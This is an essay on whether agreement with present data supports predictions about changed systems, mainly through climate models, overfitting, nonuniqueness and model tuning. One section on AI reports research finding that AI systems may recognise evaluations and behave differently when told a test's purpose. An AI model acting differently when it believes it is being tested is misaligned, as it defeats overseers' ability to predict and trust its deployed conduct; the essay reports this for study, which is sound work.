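# Does Agreement with Present Behaviour Validate Predictions about a Changed System?

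## The inference and the terms needed to judge it

A climate model is a computer program that uses physical laws and many approximations to calculate how the air, oceans, ice and land behave over decades. Researchers can start it in the nineteenth century, feed in the greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions that occurred, and compare the temperatures it produces with the thermometer record. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports in its *Frequently Asked Question 8.1* that models reproduce the past century's temperature trend with high skill once they include both human and natural influences. They also reproduce the extra warming of the Arctic and the brief cooling after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991.

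The same scientists then double the carbon dioxide in the program and see how much warmer the Earth becomes. No one has directly measured temperatures under those conditions. It is a separate question how far the program's match with the twentieth century supports its prediction, and the same question arises whenever people use a model of a system's present behaviour to predict what it will do after it changes.

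In the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), climate scientists wrote that research was "just beginning" on what a model's accuracy about past or present climate implies about the accuracy of its projections. They added that nobody could test the link directly, because no observed period had changes in forcing (imposed changes in the Earth's energy balance) exactly analogous to those expected in the twenty-first century. They therefore judged the models mainly by experience and physical reasoning, as their predecessors had.

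Weather forecasters can test their methods against new outcomes every day. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) compares two ways of predicting tomorrow's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma: repeating today's figure, or using the National Weather Service forecast. Nine in ten actual temperatures fell within 14°F of the previous day's high and within 6°F of the forecast. This shows which method is better without anyone having to understand how either works. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, point out that scientists replace a climate model long before the date it predicts. They add that even a forecasting system known to be reliable for the twentieth century would have no demonstrated reliability for the twenty-first. Scientists do run some climate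 models as weather forecasts, which checks several important processes, but the IPCC cautioned that the connection between those processes and the long-term response is not always established.

### Model, fit, calibration, held-out data, regime

A model is a representation of some part of the world that people can manipulate more easily than the thing itself. It may be a set of equations, a simulation or a curve drawn through data. The National Research Council explains the rest of the vocabulary with a bowling ball and a tower 60 metres high. Someone wants to know how long the ball would take to fall 100 metres. The model is one equation,

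t = √(2h/g),

where t is the time, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. For the sake of the example the council pretends that g is a mystery, somewhere between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. That leaves the answer for 100 metres anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds.

Timed drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres narrow the range for g. Adjusting a model's uncertain settings in this way until its output matches chosen observations is called calibration, or tuning, and the closeness of the match is the model's fit. The experimenters also drop the ball from 60 metres but leave that measurement out of the calibration. It is held-out data, which can be used to test the model because the model was not tuned to match it. The prediction for 60 metres agrees well with the measured time, but the council concedes that the confidence one should have in the figure for 100 metres "remains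 hard to quantify in any formal manner".

A regime is the set of conditions and governing relationships under which a system operates over some period. Heavy balls falling a few dozen metres through still air are one regime. Air hardly slows a bowling ball over that distance, but it matters for a basketball. The National Research Council shows that the gravity-only equation predicts fall times well for bowling balls but not for basketballs or baseballs. More drops of the bowling ball from the same tower would not have revealed this fault, even if some had been held out to test the equation.

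For a ball dropped from a tower, there is a nearly clear line between predictions inside the tested conditions and predictions outside them. But the council observes that in a simulation with hundreds of uncertain quantities, virtually any new problem lies outside the region that past observations enclose. Whether a regime has changed is therefore partly a judgement, based on knowledge of the system, about which differences matter.

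### Verification and validation

Verification and validation are different checks, though some modellers use the words interchangeably. Verification means checking whether the computer code solves its equations accurately, for example by working out a few of the tower drop times by hand and comparing them with the program's output. Validation means checking whether the equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use, for example by dropping the ball from 60 metres. A program can pass verification while solving the wrong equations, as the gravity-only program does for a basketball.

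Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. To verify a model is to establish that it is true, which they held is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. A model of groundwater or climate depends on inputs that nobody knows completely. They accepted "confirmation", which is a matter of degree, and warned that the stronger words give models undue authority, particularly when a regulator has to approve something like a nuclear waste site. The ecological modeller Rykiel (1996) noted that the literature in his field variously described validation as essential and impossible.

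Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation*, replied that the impossibility is real but ordinary. Statisticians have long known that no test proves a hypothesis, though trust in a hypothesis grows as it survives more tests. In the paper's scheme, each comparison with data multiplies the existing trust in a model by a factor that is above one for a good result and below one for a bad one. The factor depends on how well the model did and how novel the test was, so repeating an old experiment adds little.

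This seems the better way to talk, and it gives Oreskes and her colleagues most of what they wanted. It does not remove the difficulty about changed systems, however. Sornette and colleagues admit that experts have to set the novelty factor by judgement, and that the basic trouble is rating the relevance of a test whose conditions do not overlap with those of the decision. The National Research Council drew a practical rule from the same difficulty: nobody should declare a model "validated" without stating for which quantity, to what accuracy and over what range of conditions. (Philosophers develop this into the idea of adequacy for purpose.)

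### The four premises

Written out in full, the reasoning from a good match today to a prediction about a changed system needs four premises:

1. The model matches the system's present behaviour.
2. The match is evidence that the model has the governing relationships right.
3. Those relationships survive the change.
4. The change brings in nothing that the present data left untested.

Comparison with observations settles only the first premise, one quantity at a time. Confidence in climate models, for instance, is higher for temperature than for rainfall.

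Matching the data does not by itself show that the relationships in a model are correct. A correct model would match the data, but so might an incorrect one, and Oreskes and colleagues identify inferring correctness from a match as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Quite different models can fit the same observations equally well, which is known as nonuniqueness. The National Research Council illustrates the weakness of the inference with its falling balls, adding a correction to the gravity-only equation that is proportional to the height of the drop and larger for less dense balls. The corrected model fits the basketball and the baseball far better than before. But the correction was derived from the data rather than from the physics of air resistance, so the better fit adds little reason to trust the model at 200 metres, and the council regards the model's predictions for much higher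 drops as suspect.

A record of the unchanged system cannot by itself establish whether the relationships will hold after the change. Climate scientists have further support that many other forecasters lack. The IPCC lists established physical laws as a source of confidence separate from the models' success with present and past climates. These laws include the conservation of energy, which nobody expects to fail when carbon dioxide doubles. But the models also contain parametrisations, simplified formulas that stand in for processes too small or complex to compute directly. Cloud formation is the most notorious example, and no law guarantees that a formula adjusted to today's clouds will work in a warmer atmosphere. In 2007 every model predicted substantial warming, but the models differed considerably over how much, and clouds were a leading reason.

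The remaining premise concerns processes that the model omits. Such a process may play no part in the conditions used for calibration and testing but matter a great deal in the conditions of the prediction, so good agreement with the past gives little assurance about it. The National Research Council calls this a danger of all such long extrapolations and cites the forecast of temperatures under doubled carbon dioxide as an example, since the models leave out some processes of the real climate. Stainforth and colleagues named several that the models of 2007 did not include, among them the carbon cycle and the chemistry of the atmosphere and oceans.

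If one of these premises is false, the inference fails. The prediction may still come true by luck, or other evidence may support it. Refuting the inference therefore does not refute the prediction, though people on both sides of climate arguments often treat it as if it did.

### Four kinds of change

"The system changes" covers several situations, and they put strain on different premises.

Sometimes the inputs leave the observed range. Suppose a driver measures a car's braking distance at 30 and 50 kilometres an hour, finds about 5 and 14 metres, and draws a straight line between them. At 40 the line is wrong by about half a metre, too little for the driver to notice. At 100 it gives 36 metres, but the car needs about 55, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The car and the road have not changed, but the measurements at low speeds did not show clearly which relationship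 held. The weak step is therefore inferring from a good match that the relationships are right.

Parameters can also drift. A phone that ran for twenty hours on a charge when new may run for fourteen after three years. Dividing battery capacity by rate of use still gives the running time, but the capacity has shrunk, so an estimate based on the old figure is too high, and nothing in the original data would reveal the error.

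Some processes are inactive under present conditions and start only when the system changes. The temperature of a glass of water in a freezer falls along a curve that is easy to fit and extend. At 0°C it stops falling, because water gives off heat as it freezes. Measurements taken at 15, 10 and 5 degrees show no sign of this. The National Research Council uses a phase change as its example of an event that makes a prediction unreliable because the model does not account for it.

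Finally, people or machines may respond to the change itself, or to the prediction. Suppose a commuter knows from months of experience that a back road saves ten minutes. A navigation app then starts sending everyone that way, and within a week the road no longer saves any time. The commuter's data were accurate, but they came from a period when other drivers ignored the road.

Doubling carbon dioxide certainly involves inputs outside the measured range, and probably newly active processes. Climate scientists leave most of the human response out of the physics by running their models separately for several possible paths of emissions. Stainforth and colleagues compare this to describing the risk of drowning in a children's pool and at a beach with a strong undertow, without predicting which one a person will choose. Economists can seldom do this, because they are trying to predict the human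 response itself.

### What counts as the model when the system is an AI

Engineers call an AI system such as ChatGPT a "model", which can be confusing. In this inference, the AI system is the thing being predicted, as the climate is in climate modelling. The model is whatever somebody uses to predict the system, and there are two main candidates.

When evaluators predict an AI system's behaviour from a picture built up in tests, the change is the move from testing to use. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares such a picture to knowing that a high jumper's limit is two metres, which lets one predict failure at three. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made explicit forecasts of this kind. They had new AI systems answer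 messages from users' earlier conversations, estimated from the answers how often various kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, and then compared the estimates with what happened.

That move can change how the system under study behaves, a problem climate scientists don't face because clouds don't react to being observed. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats tests of an AI system's conduct as simulations of its deployment. It warns that behaviour in the test may no longer indicate behaviour in deployment if the system recognises the test and acts on that knowledge. There is evidence that beliefs about a test affect the results. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling AI systems only that they were under evaluation made no significant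 difference, while naming the right or the wrong purpose of the test moved their results substantially, in opposite directions.

The other candidate is a forecaster's curve, a line drawn through the measured abilities of successive AI systems and extended to later dates. It represents a system much larger than any single AI, including the researchers, chips, data and money that produce each new generation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically. Their reasons are of the kinds already described. Data or energy could run short, as a battery loses capacity, or AI systems could begin to speed up AI research, a process that the earlier part of the curve hardly contains. A climate scientist can still rely on the conservation of energy beyond the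 temperature record, but a forecaster extending a curve has no comparable law and needs some other argument that whatever drove past progress will continue to do so.

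## Why many different models fit the same observations

More than one model can nearly always produce the same good match with observations, and those models may disagree about what happens once the system changes. A good match is therefore weaker evidence for a model than it would be if no other model could produce it. Oreskes and colleagues make this central to their argument against calling any model of a natural system "validated".

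### The argument from open systems

A system is closed only if its description covers everything that could affect the outcome. "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" illustrates an incomplete description with a writer's promise to stay at home and revise the paper if it rains. It rains, but the writer is out because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but made no allowance for emergencies, so a visitor who found nobody in could wrongly conclude that it was false. Models of groundwater or rock chemistry never describe a closed system. A hydrologist measures how easily water passes through a small sample, then has to choose a value for a block of ground many metres across, and the relation between the two is generally unknown. A geochemist may assume that minerals and water have reached equilibrium because nobody has measured how fast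 they react, although many rocks contain evidence that they did not reach it.

Every test of a model is also a test of auxiliary assumptions like these. Oreskes, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, gives an example from astronomy. If the Earth circles the sun, as Copernicus proposed, the stars should appear to shift slightly between summer and winter. Astronomers looked for the shift, found none, and many of them rejected the theory. The theory was right, but the astronomers had wrongly assumed that the stars were near enough for their instruments to detect the shift.

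When a prediction fails, something is wrong, but it may be hard to find out what. A successful prediction is even harder to interpret. Modellers usually keep working on a model until it matches the observations, but other models may match them just as well, a problem called nonuniqueness (or, by philosophers, underdetermination). People then can't use the data to choose between the models, so they fall back on simplicity or elegance, although, according to the paper, there is little evidence that the world is simple. Two mistakes may also cancel each other and produce a good fit, often leaving the modeller no way of knowing.

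Treating a model's match with observations as proof that the model is correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose a writer stays home to work on a paper whenever it rains. A visitor who finds the writer at home working and concludes that it is raining could be wrong, because the writer may have chosen to work on a beautiful day.

That objection applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it is weak by itself. Nonuniqueness is more useful because a modeller can investigate which other models fit the observations and whether they make the same prediction.

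The paper gives two reasons why a model that matches present observations may still forecast badly. First, small errors in the inputs may have no visible effect over the period of the record but a large effect over a longer one, even if nothing in the system changes. A clock that loses a second a day will pass any ordinary check lasting an hour, but after a year it will be six minutes slow. Second, the natural system may change in ways nobody anticipated, which can spoil the forecast of a model that was correct when it was built. Hydrologists have compared the forecasts of old groundwater models with what happened afterwards. Where the forecasts failed, the usual cause was either a mistaken conception of the system or a significant change that the modellers had not anticipated. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such follow-ups. This is a small sample, but none of the models had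 predicted accurately, even though they had matched their historical data.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives an extreme example of nonuniqueness. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue will therefore fit the evidence equally well until 2100, however many more emeralds people examine, but they predict different colours for an emerald first examined after that. Goodman preferred "green" because people have often used it in predictions and have never used "grue", which is a fact about people's habits and not about emeralds. A geologist would more likely appeal to what makes emeralds green. In either case, the reason for preferring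 one hypothesis must come from something other than fit. Modellers seldom face rivals this artificial, and a new kind of observation can often separate the ones they do face.

### Two models of one degree of warming

Burning coal and oil releases carbon dioxide, which warms the Earth, and also fine particles called aerosols, which on balance cool it by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. A very simple climate model needs only one line:

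Warming = S × F / 3.9

S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming in °C from doubling carbon dioxide. F is the net forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.9 is the forcing from one doubling. Suppose greenhouse gases have contributed a forcing of 3.0 so far. Model A has a low sensitivity and weak aerosol cooling, while model B has a higher sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling.

| | Model A | Model B |
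|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, S | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Aerosol forcing today | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Net forcing today | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Warming today | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Warming if every forcing doubles | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Warming if greenhouse forcing reaches 6.0 and aerosols vanish | 2.3 °C | 4.0 °C |

Both models match today's warming exactly. They also agree about a future in which every forcing doubles, because doubling F doubles the warming for any value of S. Their predictions differ if greenhouse gases increase and the air becomes clean. In Model B, strong cooling from air pollution currently offsets a strong response to greenhouse gases, so Model B predicts more warming than Model A once that cooling is gone.

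Many other models fit as well as these two, because any pair of values for which S × (3.0 + aerosol forcing) equals 3.9 gives one degree of warming today. For example, an aerosol forcing of −1.0 with a sensitivity of 1.95 also fits, and it gives 3.0 °C in the clean-air case. More accurate thermometers would not help to choose among these models.

A model's fit to past data therefore supports predictions about the kinds of change those data contain, while predictions about other kinds of change need other evidence. In this example, greenhouse gases and aerosols grew together in the past, so the record is a good guide to a future in which they keep growing in the same proportion. We can infer very little from it about a future in which one goes up and the other goes down.

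Such evidence exists in this case. The one-line model leaves out the heat that the ocean is still absorbing, but even with that included, a higher S could offset a more negative F. Separate estimates of the aerosol forcing are more useful. *Energy Budget Constraints on the Time History of Aerosol Forcing* combines a simple energy balance model with observed surface warming and ocean heat uptake to estimate a forcing of −1.1 watts per square metre for 2005–2014, with a range from −1.8 to −0.5. Model A's −0.4 is just outside that range, and its sensitivity is below the very likely range of 2 to 5 °C in the IPCC's sixth assessment. Model A is therefore doubtful, which its match with today's warming did not show.

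### The same compensation in real climate models

Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, compared nine full climate models and two simpler ones that scientists were using to simulate the twentieth century. Total human forcing differed between models by a factor of two, largely because aerosol forcing differed by a factor of three. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have smaller total forcing, so different combinations of sensitivity and forcing could produce similar warming.

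In *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, Knutti (2008) found a weaker version of the pattern in the next generation of models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing. To test its effect, Knutti ran a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol strengths, then selected sets of runs in which the two were unrelated, weakly related or strongly related. A correlation like the one in the real models narrowed the spread of simulated temperatures by about 20%. A correlation of −0.8 narrowed it by more than half for the twentieth century and the early twenty-first. By 2100 the narrowing had almost disappeared, because greenhouse gases by then far outweighed aerosols.

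Knutti also tried adding the cooling from aerosols brightening clouds, which only 7 of the 23 models in that generation included. An extra −0.5 watts per square metre was enough to stop the simpler model from matching the observed warming. Raising the sensitivity by at least 2 °C, to an average of 5.2 °C, restored the match but made the long-term warming much larger. Knutti thought it more likely that the missing cooling was small.

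Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread*, repeated Kiehl's comparison with later models, from the fifth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments on their models. The inverse relationship accounted for 50% of the variation in Kiehl's set, 24% in Knutti's and 19% in the new one, where it was not statistically significant. Forster and colleagues saw no sign that the models were converging on the same past warming. But among the models that matched the observed warming over the past century, the relationship accounted for 74% of the variation.

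The high correlation among the matching models doesn't prove that anyone adjusted them, though modellers may well have had the temperature record in mind when they made their choices. If sensitivity times forcing has to come out near a fixed number, the models that pass will show a trade-off between the two even if nobody changed a setting. How the compensation arose hardly matters for the inference from fit to forecast, because models selected for matching past warming will still do so through different combinations of sensitivity and forcing.

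Forster and colleagues also found that the main source of disagreement between models changes over time. In a scenario with moderate emissions, differences in forcing accounted for 49% of the spread in the models' warming in 2010. For 2095 the largest share, 42%, came from differences in climate feedback, the quantity that determines sensitivity. Comparing models with present temperatures therefore mainly tests their forcing, while the forecast depends more on their feedback.

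The compensation reappeared in the sixth round of models, this time involving clouds. In *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models*, Wang, Soden and colleagues (2021) found that models in which clouds strongly amplify greenhouse warming also tend to have strong cooling from the effect of aerosols on clouds. The relationship was much tighter among the 15 models that best reproduced the past century's warming than among the other 15. Models in which both effects were strong and models in which both were weak could produce similar global average warming, but they differed in how the warming was divided between the hemispheres, because most aerosols are in the north. Models with strong aerosol cooling suppressed northern warming too much in the second half of the twentieth century, and the less sensitive models matched the observations better.

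Morgenstern (2024), in *Using historical temperature to constrain the climate sensitivity, the transient climate response*, reported a similar pattern in 16 models of the same generation, with a correlation of −0.49 between sensitivity and the temperature change due to aerosols. This is weaker evidence of compensating errors than it appears, because a more sensitive model responds more strongly to any heating or cooling, and so shows more degrees of aerosol cooling even if its aerosol forcing is the same as in other models. Smith and Forster (2021), in *Suppressed Late-20th Century Warming in CMIP6 Models Explained by Forcing and Feedbacks*, traced part of the strong aerosol cooling in these models to this stronger response. Wang and colleagues' result doesn't have this weakness, because they measured the aerosol effect in watts rather than degrees.

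### Equifinality and sloppy parameters

Climate models take so much computing time that nobody can try all their possible settings. Hydrologists, whose models of rivers and soils take less, have searched more widely. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) reports that when they try thousands of random combinations of settings, they find good fits across wide ranges of many parameters, not only close to the best fit. Beven calls this equifinality, a word that geomorphologists had long used for similar landforms with different histories. *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling* (Freer and Beven, 2001) extends the idea to models with different structures as well as different settings of one model.

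When many models fit the same observations, it is usually because they have more parameters than the data can determine. A hydrologist who adds a process to a model must also add parameters for it, often without new measurements to fix their values. Oreskes calls the result a complexity paradox: as a model includes more of the processes people believe are at work, it becomes harder to know whether a test of it means anything. Beven adds that even a mathematically perfect model would be subject to equifinality if its input data contained errors.

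When many models fit the same observations, Beven recommends keeping every model that performs acceptably and using the whole collection to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Many modellers look for the single best fit instead. Beven objects that a different stretch of data or a different way of scoring the fit may change which model fits best, and that models that fit nearly as well are too good to discard. Statisticians have criticised him for leaving the definition of "acceptable" to the modeller's judgement. That is a fair complaint about how much weight to give each model, but it does not justify reporting one model's forecast and ignoring the others.

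In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 models of biological processes such as cell division and daily rhythms. In every model, changing a few "stiff" combinations of parameters strongly affected its behaviour, while changing other, "sloppy" combinations hardly affected it. In all but one of the models, the parameter settings that gave nearly the same behaviour formed a region more than a thousand times as long in its sloppiest direction as in its stiffest.

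Models A and B differ along a sloppy combination of parameters. Raising the sensitivity from 1.95 to 2.05 and strengthening the aerosol forcing from −1.0 to −1.1 leaves present warming almost unchanged. Raising the sensitivity alone would change it noticeably.

Gutenkunst and colleagues found that predicting a sloppy model's behaviour from separately measured parameters requires measurements that are both very precise and complete, and that one poorly known parameter is often enough to ruin the prediction. Fitting all the parameters together leaves each one uncertain but constrains the important combinations.

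### How much a fit says about a given prediction

Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, give a formula for how much uncertainty remains in a prediction after a model has been fitted:

Variance of the prediction ≈ gᵀH⁻¹g

H is a table of numbers (a matrix) recording how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from their best values, in each direction. It represents the information in the data. The letter g, which here has nothing to do with gravity, is a list of how much the prediction changes when each parameter changes a little. The formula is easier to read when it is split into the separate directions of H:

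Variance ≈ (g₁² / λ₁) + (g₂² / λ₂) + …

Each λ measures how tightly the data constrain the model in one direction, and each g measures how much the prediction changes in that direction. In a sloppy direction λ is tiny, so the term becomes very large unless g is also very small. In general, a fit can support a prediction even when the parameters are very uncertain, provided that the prediction does not depend on the parameter combinations that the data constrain poorly.

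In the middle case of the one-line climate model, the sensitivity is 1.95 and the aerosol forcing is −1.0. Suppose the measured warming of 1.0 °C has a standard error of 0.1 °C. If every forcing doubles, the predicted warming is 2.0 °C, with a standard error of 0.2 °C. For the clean-air future, the temperature record alone sets no limit on the error, because one λ is zero and the prediction changes along the corresponding direction.

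Adding an independent estimate of the aerosol forcing, with an error of 0.4, changes the clean-air prediction to 3.0 °C with an error of about 0.7. Perfect temperature measurements would reduce that error only to 0.6, while aerosol measurements with an error of 0.1 would reduce it to about 0.3. A better fit may do almost nothing to improve the prediction if it comes from more data of a kind that was already plentiful.

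Morgenstern calculated a matrix of this sort for climate models. He treated the observed temperature record as a sum of greenhouse warming, aerosol cooling and natural influences, and asked how far each model's greenhouse and aerosol parts could be scaled up or down. For every model, one λ was close to zero, in the direction where greenhouse warming and aerosol cooling grow together and cancel. In the British model HadGEM3-GC31-LL, greenhouse gases cause about 2 °C of warming by 2020 and aerosols take away about 0.9 °C. Cutting the greenhouse part by around 30% and the aerosol part by around 75% matched the record best, and left a total of about 1.2 °C instead of 1.1 °C. The totals are nearly the same, but in a world with clean air the original model would give about 2 °C of warming and the scaled version about 1.4 °C.

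The small λ was not quite zero, mainly because emissions of sulphur dioxide, from which many aerosols form, began to fall late in the twentieth century while greenhouse gases kept rising. The earlier record did not contain this combination. Morgenstern expects the effects of aerosols and greenhouse gases to become easier to tell apart as aerosols decline further.

The formula can mislead because it approximates curves as straight lines. In the clean-air example, suppose the thermometer is perfect and the aerosol forcing may be off by two standard errors, or 0.8, either way. The formula gives a range of 1.8 to 4.2 °C, but calculating the two extremes exactly gives 2.1 to 5.0 °C. The formula therefore misses the most worrying values, those above 4.2 °C. In a model of cell signalling, by contrast, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the formula greatly exaggerated the uncertainty. They recommend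 running the model with many parameter sets that fit the data and looking at the spread of the results, which takes more computing but avoids the straight-line approximation.

### When nonuniqueness does no harm

If every model that fits the data makes the same prediction, it does not matter which of them is right. The cell-signalling model, for example, had 48 parameters. After its builders fitted them to 68 data points, every parameter was still uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Yet the model gave precise predictions of how the cells would behave under interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Because the interventions created conditions that were not in the original data, the confirmed predictions are a real success rather than another good fit.

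Similarly, Knutti found that climate projections for the next few decades hardly depended on the strength of the aerosol forcing, provided that the ratio of aerosol to greenhouse forcing stayed about the same. Under that condition, someone forecasting those decades didn't need to settle the dispute between models like A and B. Oreskes and her colleagues are right that matching observations can't identify the true model, but many predictions can be made without identifying it.

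This reply refers to "every" model, but people can check only the models that someone has built. Knutti describes the climate models of 2008 as an "ensemble of opportunity". They were the models that research centres happened to have, they shared some biases, and they probably did not cover the full range of possibilities. Sixteen of the 23 did not include the brightening of clouds by aerosols. If all sixteen had agreed on a forecast that depended on that process, their agreement would have been no evidence that the forecast was right.

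Running one model with thousands of settings does not solve this. The matrix H covers only the parameters in the model, and a process that nobody included has no parameter to vary. Gutenkunst and colleagues say they set aside uncertainty about a model's structure to study its parameters. Nobody can check every conceivable alternative either, since someone can always invent another predicate like grue or draw another curve through the record of AI progress.

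Beven complains that modellers rarely search for good models other than the best one. They could go further and look for the model that fits the data acceptably but differs most from the others in its prediction. This search would include models with different processes as well as different settings. It can be done by hand in a minute for the one-line climate model, but it is slow and needs a lot of computing for a full climate model. Even a long search that finds no such rival is weak evidence if all the candidates share the same omission.

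## Whether data used to tune a model can also support it

Climate modellers know how much the Earth warmed in the twentieth century before they finish building a model, and some adjust the model until it warms by the same amount. Many people, including climate scientists, think such a match is no evidence for the model, just as a student who has seen the answers to an exam can get full marks without understanding the subject. The IPCC's 2007 assessment states that if modellers have tuned a model to an observation, its agreement with that observation "cannot be used to build confidence in that model". Using the same observation both to tune a model and to support it is usually called double counting.

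### The Bayesian reply

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, quote that sentence and reject the rule. They take the Bayesian view that evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the support. On this view, tuning a model is an ordinary test of many hypotheses at once, because each combination of settings is a hypothesis and some make the data more probable than others.

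Their more controversial claim is that the same data can also support one type of model over another. They compare straight lines, y = at + b, with curves, y = at² + b, where a and b can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose we measure y at times 0, 1 and 2 and get 2, 4 and 6, with a standard error of 1. The line with a = 2 and b = 2 passes through all three points, while the best curve misses one of them by 1. To compare the two types, we calculate the probability of the data under each model, then average over the 16 lines and over the 16 curves. The average for the lines is about 2.3 times as high. We can therefore use the same three measurements both to choose the best settings and to give some support to lines over curves, without holding any data back.

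Because this method uses an average, a model that could have matched any observation gains little support from matching the actual one. Suppose one climate model has an aerosol setting that lets it produce any warming from 0 to 2 °C with equal ease, while another can only produce between 0.9 and 1.1 °C. If the observed warming falls in that narrow range, it favours the second model by a factor of ten, even if the first is tuned to match exactly. The method also gives the right answer about the exam. Full marks were certain whether or not the student understood the subject, so the likelihood ratio is one and the marks are no evidence either way.

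Steele and Werndl find that climate scientists already reason this way. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that included both natural and human influences on climate with models that included only human ones. They used the temperature record to tune aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity in both groups. The versions that best matched the record all included natural influences. The same record had narrowed the aerosol forcing to between 0 and −1.5 watts per square metre and supported including natural influences.

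Counting one piece of evidence as if it were two is a real mistake, closely related to double counting. A detective who suspects a rich guest because of an expensive earring at the crime scene cannot then present the earring as further proof. Modellers can make a similar mistake without noticing if they discard the models that failed to match the record and then treat the remaining models' match as new support. Steele and Werndl's remedy is to count the evidence once, which does not require separate data for tuning and testing.

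They also distinguish double counting from the worry that past data may be irrelevant to the future. Holding back half of the record would not address that worry, because the held-back half is also from the past.

### When the order matters

In *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, Frisch (2014) disagrees with both the climate scientists' rule and Steele and Werndl. Frisch defends "weak predictivism", the view that in some cases a successful prediction supports a model more than a match with data used to build it does. Frisch considers climate model tuning one of those cases.

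In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober suggest why it might matter whether a theory was fitted to known data or predicted new data. Every set of measurements contains noise, meaning accidental variation that will not recur. A flexible model can overfit, matching the noise as well as the underlying pattern, which makes its predictions worse. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting. An outsider often can't tell how careful the scientists were, but a successful prediction is a sign that they did not overfit.

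This seems to deserve more weight in climate science than Steele and Werndl give it. Their calculation needs an average over all the settings a model might have had, and nobody can run a full climate model often enough to compute one. Nor does anyone keep a complete list of the versions that modellers tried and abandoned. A successful prediction is useful partly because it does not depend on knowing either the average or the list.

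A standard formula shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a modeller adjusts k settings to get the best match with n measurements, and the noise in each measurement has variance σ². If the model has the right form and its output changes in proportion to its settings, the average squared errors to expect are:

Error on the tuning data = σ² × (1 − k/n)

Error on new data = σ² × (1 + k/n)

On average, each extra setting absorbs one measurement's share of the noise. This makes the match with the tuning data look better. But the absorbed noise is now part of the model, so it adds the same amount to the error when the modeller predicts new measurements. With 20 measurements and a noise variance of 1, the figures are:

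| Adjustable settings | Error on tuning data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The model with 20 settings matches the tuning data perfectly and predicts worst. The Akaike information criterion, a common score for comparing models, corrects for this. It takes the logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of a model, then subtracts the number of settings. *Model Selection* explains that some such penalty is needed because the danger of overfitting grows with the number of hypotheses the modeller could have chosen from.

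Counting a model's settings does not always show how well it will predict. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the finding in machine learning that a system can match noisy data exactly and still predict well. The formula also assumes that the new measurements come from the same conditions as the old ones, so it does not apply to a changed regime. Nor does it cover nonuniqueness, which can mislead a modeller even when the data contain no noise.

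### Held-out data that modellers consult repeatedly

Testing a model on held-out data protects well against overfitting the first time. If the modeller then changes the model, tests it again on the same data and keeps whichever version scores better, those data have begun to influence the choice of model.

Suppose 20 people flip coins to guess whether it rained on each of 100 past days. Each person will be right about 50 times on average, but the best of the 20 will typically be right about 59 times. It would be a mistake to report that score as evidence of skill, because it is due to luck and the same person can expect to get about 50 right on another 100 days. A modeller who tries 20 versions of a model on the same held-out data and publishes the best score has the same problem. Choosing between versions by their scores is a way of tuning the model to those data, even if no setting was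 ever fitted to them.

A climate research centre can decide not to tune its model to the twentieth-century temperature record, but its staff have all seen that record. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* that even the modellers find it hard to be sure the record has had no influence. Modellers may stop adjusting a sensitive setting once the model matches the record well, or replace a formula because they suspect it produces too much warming.

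### How climate modellers tune

Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 said they adjusted settings to give their models desired properties. The most common target was the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space, which 70% of the centres rated decisive. An error of one watt per square metre in this balance changes a model's average temperature by about 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts per square metre, uncertain by several watts, so modellers usually adjust the cloud settings.

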